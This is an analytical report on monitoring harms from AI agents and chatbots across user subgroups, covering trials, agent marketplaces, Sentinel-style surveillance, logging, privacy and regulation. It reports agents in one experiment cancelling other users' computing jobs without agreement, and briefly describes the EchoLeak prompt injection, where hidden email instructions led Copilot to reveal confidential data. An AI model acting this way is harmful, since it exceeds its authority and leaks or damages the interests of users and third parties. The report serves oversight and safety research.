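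The researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot beyond that minimum, so the findings about heavy use are correlations. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely on average and spent less time with other people, but Fang and colleagues say holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Even the comparison between voice and text is uncertain. After adjusting for daily use, the engaging voice was associated with 0.11 points less emotional dependence than text, on a five-point scale. But people with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If the voice caused some of this extra use, and use increases dependence, the adjustment removes part of the harm from the estimate. Dependence rose by 0.10 points, apparently for each additional minute of daily use. At that rate, the extra 1.8 minutes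 would be associated with 0.18 points more dependence, which is larger than the 0.11-point reduction. An operator should first compare the arms without adjusting for anything the assigned version could have changed.

The nine conditions averaged 109 people each. A vulnerable group that made up 5% of participants would have had five or six people in each condition, far too few to detect a difference. People with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached were lonelier at the end of the trial, but this result was exploratory, and researchers cannot assign this trait at random.

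### Agents that bargain and shop for people

When an agent buys, sells or books something, one person's gain can be another's loss. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had language models bargain with each other over real products. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which shopping agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their possessions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested groups in which each simulated user had its own agent.

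| Experiment | Who lost | Size of the loss | Did they notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | Buyers and sellers with weaker agents | Buyers paid 1% to 2% more; sellers received 7% to 14% less | No human users |
| Bansal and colleagues | Businesses whose offers arrived late | First offers won 60% to 100% of sales | No human users |
| Anthropic | People with the weaker model | About $2.70 less per sale and $2.45 more per purchase | No clear sign that they did |
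| Paliskara and colleagues | Users with separate agents, compared with users who shared one | In group orders and bookings, agents honoured one user's special request about half as often | No human users |

Zhu and colleagues gave each seller's agent a wholesale cost and each buyer's agent a budget, then told both to get the best price. They used one strong model on both sides as the baseline, then replaced the model on one side at a time with a weaker one. The percentages in the table come from the 39 bargains that every pairing completed. They are based on average payments of more than $1 million, so expensive items such as real estate dominate them. When a seller's price falls by 14%, the seller's profit falls by more than 14% because the cost of the item stays the same.

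Weaker models sometimes spent more than the buyer's budget, but only when the budget was below the retail price. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did this most often, in 12% of cases across all budgets. Agents with generous budgets bargained less, and their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller. An operator who compared only average prices could miss that agents were committing poorer users to purchases they couldn't afford. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these rates are probably out of date, but an operator could run the same comparison on current models.

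In the Microsoft market, speed mattered more than almost anything else because every model strongly preferred the first offer it received. Third offers were almost never accepted in most tests, and even where the preference was weakest, agents chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A small restaurant with a slow agent could lose most of its business this way without learning why. When the search showed 100 businesses instead of three, the total value customers got from their purchases also fell, by 4% with one model and by 65% with another. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because agents were more likely to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept an early offer. The customers' requests were all invented, and the market never changed in response to past results, so slow businesses had no chance to adapt.

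Project Deal is the only one of the four that asked people for their opinions. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents then traded without consulting them, in four parallel versions of the market. In two versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead.

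The Opus users completed about two more deals each than the Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the price effects could be overstated if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

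People rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is the midpoint. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker models didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are weak evidence. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. If 65% of people really did prefer Opus, the test would have detected it only about 30% of the time. Most people still plausibly wouldn't notice, because a seller who gets $38 for a bike doesn't normally see the deal that a better agent would have made. This supports comparing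 prices, as suggested earlier, instead of waiting for complaints.

Paliskara and colleagues compared separate agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. They used 77 scenarios across four settings, in which users had to share something such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings. In the computing setting, agents based on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result even when they could message each other, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

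In the clinic scenarios, agents did worse when a patient's information came in pieces over several calls rather than in one. Each simulated patient needed an urgent appointment, and success also required a new appointment for anyone who had to give one up. With agents based on GPT-5.6-sol, separate agents' success rate fell from 93% with a single call to 57% with several, while the coordinator's fell only from 97% to 93%. A clinic that tested its agents only on people who explain everything at once would miss this difference, and the affected patients might well include people who are confused, very ill or dependent on relatives to call for them.

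In the computing scenarios, some models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without agreement, about four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually had a better group score than other runs of the same scenario, even though the users whose jobs were cancelled were worse off. Another AI model judged whether there had been agreement, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

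Giving everyone an agent does not have to cause these losses. In the clinic, telling the Opus 5 agents to book urgent patients promptly and act on information from relatives raised their success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

### When one person's version affects someone else

The usual analysis of a trial assumes that each person's result depends only on which version of the agent that person gets. When agents compete or share resources, one person's version often affects other people's results, which statisticians call interference.

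In Project Deal, for example, switching from Haiku to Opus adds $2.68 to the price when the seller does it and takes off $2.45 when the buyer does. If both switch, the price rises by only about 23 cents. An A/B test would correctly find that Opus users get better prices than Haiku users, but giving everyone Opus would hardly change prices, because much of the advantage came at the expense of people with Haiku. People might still benefit if better agents found more deals worth making.

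Interference can also make a harmful version look good. If half the researchers who share a computing budget get a new version of an agent, and it cancels other people's jobs, the researchers with the old version lose work. An ordinary comparison of the two groups would count their loss as an advantage of the new version.

Some harms appear only when many people use the same version of an agent. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 agents chose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. When an added sentence warned them that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road, and their average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching roads. A trial that gave the warning to one agent in fifty could not have revealed the congestion,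 because it came from many agents reacting the same way.

In groups of agents and humans, the humans increasingly took the emptier road. With 15 agents and five humans, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the humans' averaged 44. If the agents had been travelling for real users, those users would have faced most of the delay. Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing whole populations of agents and reporting who is made worse off.

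One remedy is to randomise whole markets, clinics or cities, so that people who affect each other get the same version. This requires more people, because those in the same place tend to have similar results. If each clinic has *m* patients and the correlation between their results is ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 100 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 3, so the 4,700 people per arm become about 14,000, or 140 clinics per arm.

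An operator can also vary the share of users who get the new agent, to measure its effect on people who keep the old one. It might give the new agent to 10% of users in some cities and 90% in others, then compare users of the old agent between the two groups of cities. If they do worse in the 90% cities, the new agent is probably harming them. Project Deal had a similar design, with two markets where every agent was Opus and two with a mix of models, but four markets with the same participants are too few to measure such an effect reliably.

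Neither design helps if the operator records results only for its own users. The restaurants that responded late in the Microsoft market would not appear in the shopping agent's user log, so someone would also have to collect data from businesses.

### Deciding who gets the worse version

Releasing an untested update to everyone exposes more people to its faults than a randomised trial does and provides less evidence, though random assignment can feel more like experimenting on people. Suppose an update doubles a group's rate of harm from 0.5% to 1.0%. A trial that gave the new version to 4,700 members of the group would harm about 24 more of them than the old version would. Releasing the update immediately to all 100,000 members would harm 500 more. The argument for a trial is strongest when the operator doesn't know which version is safer and stops the trial as soon as it has a good answer.

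That uncertainty ends when one version proves clearly harmful. Keeping a holdback group on an agent known to encourage self-harm, just to measure the size of the effect, would be very hard to defend. A holdback is easier to justify when the operator is unsure whether a new feature helps, as with the AI tutors.

Deciding whether to stop is harder when groups respond differently. In the software update that Adam and colleagues analysed, stopping everywhere would have denied two regions an improvement, while continuing everywhere would have harmed at least one other. They suggest that an investigator might stop only for the harmed group if the harm is mild, and for everyone if it is serious. Stopping only for the harmed group leaves it with the old version, possibly for a long time if the developer has little commercial reason to fix the fault.

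Excluding vulnerable people from the start has a similar drawback. An operator could reasonably keep minors out of the first release of a companion agent. But if it never includes them in a trial, it will have no randomised evidence about them when the agent reaches everyone, like a drug company that leaves old people out of its trials. Assigning a larger share of a small group to the new version would produce evidence about that group sooner, but would expose more of its members to the risk.

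Project Deal shows one way to limit the harm. Participants did not learn until the end that Anthropic was comparing models and that some of them had weaker agents. But they carried out only the trades from an all-Opus market, so nobody lost money by being assigned Haiku. An operator could similarly have two versions of an agent plan the same purchase, then carry out only one plan. This would work less well for a companion agent, whose effects depend on the person's reactions over weeks.

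Even when users have agreed to a trial, the people their agents deal with usually haven't. A shopkeeper can't easily avoid bargaining with an experimental agent, and may not know it is experimental. An operator should therefore decide in advance how much harm to such people would be enough to stop the trial.

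## The data that surveillance would need

In 2007 the US Congress told the FDA to build a system that looks for harm in health records, so that the agency would depend less on voluntary reports. The result was Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems that answers the FDA's questions about drug safety. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) counts 128.7 million people with active coverage in the network in April 2024. Sentinel is a useful model for monitoring AI agents because the organisations that hold the records never hand them over.

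### How Sentinel works

Each insurer or health system converts its records into a shared format and runs software that checks more than 900 features of the data for errors. When the FDA has a question, the Operations Center writes one program and sends it to the data holders. Each holder runs the program on its own computers and returns de-identified results, as FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* explains. The results are typically summaries, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*.

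The shared format is built around enrolment, the period when a plan covers a person and would receive that person's medical bills. Without it, an analyst could not tell a patient who stayed healthy from one who changed insurer. An agent's records likewise need to show when each user had an account, because a user with no recorded harm in March may have closed the account in February. The format also links 11.8 million births to the mothers, so that researchers can study how a drug taken by a mother affects her child. For an agent, the equivalent would be a link from the user's task to other people it affected, such as a shopkeeper or job applicant.

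Sentinel helped confirm a harm in a small group. A published case described an infant with dangerously low blood sugar after treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to see how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell too low. The results and other evidence led to label changes about the risk to children and to people who can't communicate their symptoms.

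It has a weaker record of finding harms nobody suspected. Two of its open-ended searches had produced statistically significant alerts by the time of the assessment, and the FDA closed both after an initial look.

The Sentinel Operations Center also lists why its main system could not study certain safety concerns between 2022 and 2024. One concern can appear in several rows, and the figures leave out concerns mainly about pregnancy outcomes.

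| Reason | Safety concerns |
| --- | --- |
| Missing laboratory results or other structured clinical data | 60 |
| Medical codes could not identify the condition well enough | 43 |
| Nobody had validated a way to find the condition from codes | 25 |
| Patients were not followed for long enough | 25 |
| Too few patients | 3 |

The records usually failed because they didn't describe what had happened to patients in enough detail, and almost never because they covered too few patients. An agent's operator will probably have the same problem, because it will have logs of millions of tasks but know little about how they turned out.

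### Device reports on medical AI

The FDA also collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

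In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing the devices' safety. One of their criticisms is that the reports have no good way to describe problems specific to AI, such as a model that becomes less accurate as the patients change. If a third of reports don't reveal whether the AI was involved, splitting them by age or sex won't help much. A reporting form for agents should therefore capture the technical details automatically instead of relying on the person who was harmed to supply them.

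### A record for agents, field by field

Many agents involve at least two companies, a developer that trains the underlying model and a deployer that builds a product on it or offers it to customers. A bank that uses another company's model to manage accounts is a deployer. A shared format for agents would need at least the following fields.

| Field | What it should contain | Who usually has it |
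| --- | --- | --- |
| Version and configuration | Model version, standing instructions, connected tools, dates of changes | Developer and deployer, each in part |
| Deployer | The business offering the agent, and the market | Deployer; often the developer |
| Task | The kind of request, from a fixed list, and its language | Deployer |
| Exposure | All tasks and active users, including those without complaints | Deployer |
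| Action log | Each action, the response to it, any error, and the time | Deployer; the website or bank the agent acted on |
| Harm code | What happened to the person, how serious it was, who judged it | Nobody, in a shared form |
| Later outcome | Refunds, reopened accounts, financial loss, injury | Banks, shops, hospitals, the user |
| Group attributes | Age band, first language, disability, and how the record-keeper learned them | The user; sometimes the deployer |

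Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose collecting much of the technical data that surveillance would need. They want to explain individual failures, which they trace to the system's design, the circumstances of the task, and errors in how the agent handled it. An incident report would give the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, and the tools involved. Companies would keep fuller records for investigators, including prompts, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and the state of a tool before and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

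Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Copilot may have failed to recognise the instructions as malicious, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell which from public information, but the logs might have shown it.

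But the details that explain one failure are not enough to compare groups of users. Ezell and colleagues want companies to store logs with timestamps, locations, and anonymous identifiers for users and sessions. None of these data show whether someone uses a screen reader. Their framework is a proposal and has not been tested on a company's real logs.

### Why developers often cannot see the outcome

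Suppose a bank's agent wrongly closes a blind customer's account. The model's developer may have the text that passed through the model, which looks like a routine closure. The bank knows it reopened the account a week later. The customer knows that the confirmation page did not work with a screen reader, and a consumer agency has the customer's complaint. Because each party has only part of the information, none of them can calculate alone how often this happens to blind customers.

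Contracts and privacy law make it hard to combine the data. Rao and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that logs may contain personal data a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Attendees at their workshop also complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 index of what major developers disclose. The developers scored 15% on average for disclosing their models' effects in use, the lowest of any area.

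The developer of a model that anyone can download may not even know how many people use it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the companies hosting such models could publish counts of downloads, queries or users. These counts would help estimate total exposure, but not any group's share of it.

Sentinel's approach would avoid part of this problem. The bank could keep its records in a shared format, run a program written by a regulator, and return only the number of tasks and wrongful closures in each group. But Sentinel works partly because insurers already record bills in standard codes to get paid. Deployers have no such reason to describe tasks and harms in a standard way.

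### Identifiers and how long to keep logs

An airline that receives a booking may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent made it, or which agent. An identifier attached to the request could name the agent's product and version, so the airline could count cancellations for each. A second identifier, for the agent's particular run, would let an investigator find the matching log.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that tool providers could refuse service to agents without identifiers. It also notes that investigators may have to combine logs when one agent continues another's work. If a travel agent passes a booking to a payment agent, each agent's log can look normal even if the traveller paid twice.

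Such identifiers are still immature. Rao and colleagues mention a proposal to add credentials for agents to OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one service act on a user's account. They also warn that an identifier can expose someone even if it contains no name, because the times and details of an agent's activity may reveal whom it was working for. The product and version are usually enough for counting harms, so airlines and regulators would not routinely need the identifier for each run.

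Logs also have to last until the harm appears. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers had agreements that it would store nothing by default. If an agent makes a booking in March for an August flight and picks the wrong day, a 30-day log will be gone by the time the traveller reaches the airport. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents with riskier tasks or tools, such as those that make purchases.

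A cheaper option is to delete the conversation but keep a short coded record of the task. The operator can still count exposures and add a later refund to the record. But nobody can search afterwards for a kind of harm that the codes did not include. The operator could reduce this problem by keeping full logs for a small random sample of tasks, and sampling small groups at a higher rate.

### Coding the harm

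In the earlier example of a cancelled flight, the label "booking error" describes the result and "unauthorised action" describes how it came about. Separate codes for the result and its cause would make companies' counts easier to compare. The result might be coded as "lost booking". For the cause, companies could adapt the four kinds of error that Ezell and colleagues distinguish: the agent overlooked something, misunderstood it, made a poor decision or carried out an action badly. They stress that these labels describe behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind.

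An analyst would use the first code to count harms and the second to look for a shared cause. Portuguese speakers might lose bookings mainly because the agent misunderstands dates or mainly because a payment page fails halfway, and the two causes need different remedies.

Even MedDRA, the standard list of medical terms, has gaps. In the Sentinel assessment, seven of the safety concerns that the system could not study had outcomes with no suitable MedDRA term. A list for agents would also need an "other" category, and somebody would have to read the entries in it.

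A code that identifies a harm accurately in one group may not do so in another. Eight of Sentinel's unstudied concerns involved progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection. Researchers already had a method for finding the infection in insurance claims, and about 90% of the cases the method identified were real. The FDA still wanted either a review of medical charts or a method developed in people with multiple sclerosis, the patients the drugs were for. For the same reason, an operator should check its harm codes separately in each major language.

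### Designing a channel for public reports

Bommasani and colleagues list four decisions for any reporting system: which events count, what information a report contains, who must or may report, and who receives the results. They recommend requiring developers to report and letting users do so voluntarily. They also suggest starting with a short, narrowly defined list of harms, because broad criteria have sometimes buried useful reports among trivial ones.

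That advice conflicts with another of their aims, to find harms that nobody expected. A sensible compromise would be a short list for the mandatory reports and an open question for the public, because the first version of any list is unlikely to include an unfamiliar failure of a screen reader.

Dai and colleagues add that someone should analyse reports together and decide beforehand what pattern would trigger action. They contrast the US vaccine database, which analysts search for unusual patterns, with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database. The bureau sends each complaint to the company, which has to reply. Researchers have found worrying trends in the pooled complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from them. Their account may understate the database's influence, since the bureau has said that complaints inform its supervision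 and enforcement.

The design of the reporting form affects which harms people report. A "report a problem" button beside each answer suits a single bad reply, but works poorly for a partner or parent who has watched someone become dependent on a chatbot over several weeks. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest that some systems accept reports about long series of interactions, and from people close to the user. They also ask whether publishing summaries of current reports would encourage more people to take part. It might, but the reports would then influence one another, and the betting test described earlier assumes that they are independent.

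To allow comparisons between groups, the form should include optional questions about attributes such as age band and language, and it should work with assistive software. It should also automatically attach the version and a reference to the log. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI already lets users include a conversation's identifier with their feedback so that staff can find the records. An outside body would need the company's cooperation to find them.

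Dai and colleagues point out that independent channels are often hard to sustain. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked whether Uber had underpaid its couriers, no longer exists. Many such projects depend on grants, which are a poor basis for monitoring a product over several years.

### Privacy and small groups

The smaller a group is, the more an average hides harm to it and the easier its members are to identify. A table showing one wrongful closure among blind customers in a small town may let neighbours identify the person. A common precaution is to hide every count below some limit, such as 11, but that would hide the counts that subgroup surveillance depends on.

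Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures instead. Its strength depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any possible result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.5, that factor is about 1.65, so the published figure reveals little about any individual.

Suppose an operator publishes the number of harmed users in a group, and each person can change the count by at most one. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1 ÷ ε, which is 2 here. The standard deviation is then:

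√2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2.8

Differential privacy adds random noise to published counts. It protects everyone equally, but nearly all the loss of accuracy falls on small groups. If the true count is 8, the published figure will fall outside the range from 2 to 14 about one time in twenty. For a count of 800, the same noise is about 0.4% of the total.

The noise can also affect whether a signal appears. If a group normally has 3 harmed users a month, chance produces 8 or more about 1.2% of the time. With the noise included, a published figure of 8 or more appears about 6.3% of the time, so a figure of 8 is no longer significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for testing many groups.

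Publishing every week requires much more noise. If the same person can affect all 52 weekly counts and the operator wants a total ε of 0.5 for the year, each count gets an ε of about 0.01. The standard deviation of the noise rises to about 147, which makes a count of 8 meaningless.

It is therefore better for the organisation that holds the exact counts to run the tests on them and release only the findings, which is close to what Sentinel does. The findings can still reveal something about individuals, but far less than a weekly table for every group would. The public would have to trust the operator to run the tests honestly, unless a regulator supplied the program and checked that the operator ran it on complete data.

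### Asking people or guessing

Operators can learn users' attributes by asking them or by inferring the attributes from behaviour, names or location. Asking is generally more accurate, and people know what they have disclosed. But many won't answer, and those with the most to fear from disclosure may be the least willing.

Surveying a sample of users also reaches few people in small groups. If 20,000 randomly chosen users answer and 1% use a screen reader, the sample includes only 200 screen-reader users. At a harm rate of 1.5%, the operator should expect three harms among them. It would need to invite far more people or let all users record their needs in the settings, which could also improve the service.

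An operator can infer group membership for every user, but the errors don't cancel out. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) inferred mortgage applicants' race from their location. When they assigned an applicant to a race if the estimated probability passed a threshold, they generally overestimated the disparity in loan decisions, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold. When they instead counted each applicant partly toward each race, in proportion to the probabilities, they tended to underestimate the disparity. An operator could therefore change the apparent size of a disparity by choosing a different method.

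Harm from an agent can change which group a user appears to belong to. Suppose an operator infers language from what users type. Of 1,000 Portuguese speakers, the agent harms 100. Because it works badly in Portuguese, 60 of the harmed users and 90 of the others switch to English, and the software labels them as English speakers. The group still labeled as Portuguese speakers has 40 harmed users out of 850, a rate of 4.7% instead of 10%. Using the language people chose when they opened their accounts would avoid this particular error.

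Sentinel's data format now records whether patients reported their race and ethnicity themselves or software estimated them. Agents' records should do the same, so that an analyst can check whether a disparity appears among people who stated their own group. Inferring users' disability or ethnicity without telling them creates a sensitive record that they may not know exists and cannot correct.

### What the law requires

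None of the main laws on AI monitoring and incident reporting requires companies to publish harm rates by subgroup. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Law | Who it covers | What it produces | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Monitoring after release; reports of serious incidents to national authorities | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
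| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Now |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Reports of catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Now |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly count of referrals to crisis services, with a description of safety procedures | From July 2027 |
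| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Reports of serious safety incidents | From 2027 |

The EU's high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants but would usually exclude an agent that books holidays. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to the two dates in the table (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

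Article 72 comes closest to what subgroup surveillance needs, because it requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. However, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the Act specifies no method for the analysis. A provider could therefore apparently monitor only average performance across all users. The Act also doesn't require anyone to combine or publish the incident reports that different authorities receive. Article 73 covers breaches of fundamental rights, so some of these reports may describe discrimination, but rates of harm can't be calculated from reports of serious cases without knowing how many people in each group used the system.

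As passed in 2024, Article 10(5) of the Act allows but does not require providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must follow safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. The article covers data used to train and test a system, so it is less certain that the permission extends to monitoring after release.

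SB 53 and the RAISE Act target disasters, so an agent that wrongly closed the accounts of 10,000 blind customers would probably trigger neither. SB 243 covers a more everyday harm and has special protections for minors, but its yearly count of referrals does not have to separate minors from adults. The count is also hard to interpret, because referrals rise when more people use a chatbot, when more of them are in distress, or when the software gets better at detecting it.

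Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure whether companies do the kind of monitoring that these laws describe. They found no public evidence of it in 77.1% of 480 cases from the AI Incident Database. A company's own monitoring had revealed only 24 of the cases (5%).

This is weak evidence about compliance because the EU duties for high-risk systems had not begun, software searched news-based reports for keywords, and problems that companies fix quietly seldom reach the database. Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5% of internally detected cases at least partly met Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. But they used how a case was detected as one criterion for meeting Article 72, so much of that gap resulted from their scoring method.

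### Cost and liability

Companies have reasonable objections to collecting all this data. Rao and colleagues list money, computing power, trained staff and administrative burden among the barriers to monitoring. Bommasani and colleagues reply that incident reporting is comparatively inexpensive, since companies bear the cost only when something goes wrong, and the detail required can depend on how serious the incident was. They acknowledge that governments need staff to read the reports. The US system for mandatory cyberattack reports is estimated to cost billions of dollars to run over ten years, though they think the benefits are likely to be far greater.

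Their reply does not fully cover subgroup surveillance, which also needs a record of the tasks that went well. Most of that record can be a table of totals. With five versions, 50 kinds of task and 20 groups, an operator would store 5,000 task counts a day, which costs almost nothing. Finding out what happened to people afterwards and having reviewers check the harm codes are expensive, but the operator can do both on samples.

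Liability may be the greater deterrent. A company that measures harm to blind users creates evidence that a court could use against it, while a company that never asks about disability can say it did not know. The company that looks hardest for harm will also appear to have the most dangerous product. Bommasani and colleagues suggest confidential reports and safe harbours, which protect those who report from some penalties. Aviation has both, including a confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. US rules on drug and device reports also let a company state that a report is not an admission that its product caused the harm.

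A safe harbour should protect reporting but leave injured people free to sue over the harm. Otherwise a company could gain immunity by filing a report. If every operator in a market had to run the same program on its records, a careful company would no longer look worse than its competitors for being the only one to count harms.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers could be exempt from mandatory reporting if they test sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results. This would be a mistake for small groups, because it would excuse companies from reporting harms that their tests missed, including harms to users whom the tests didn't represent.
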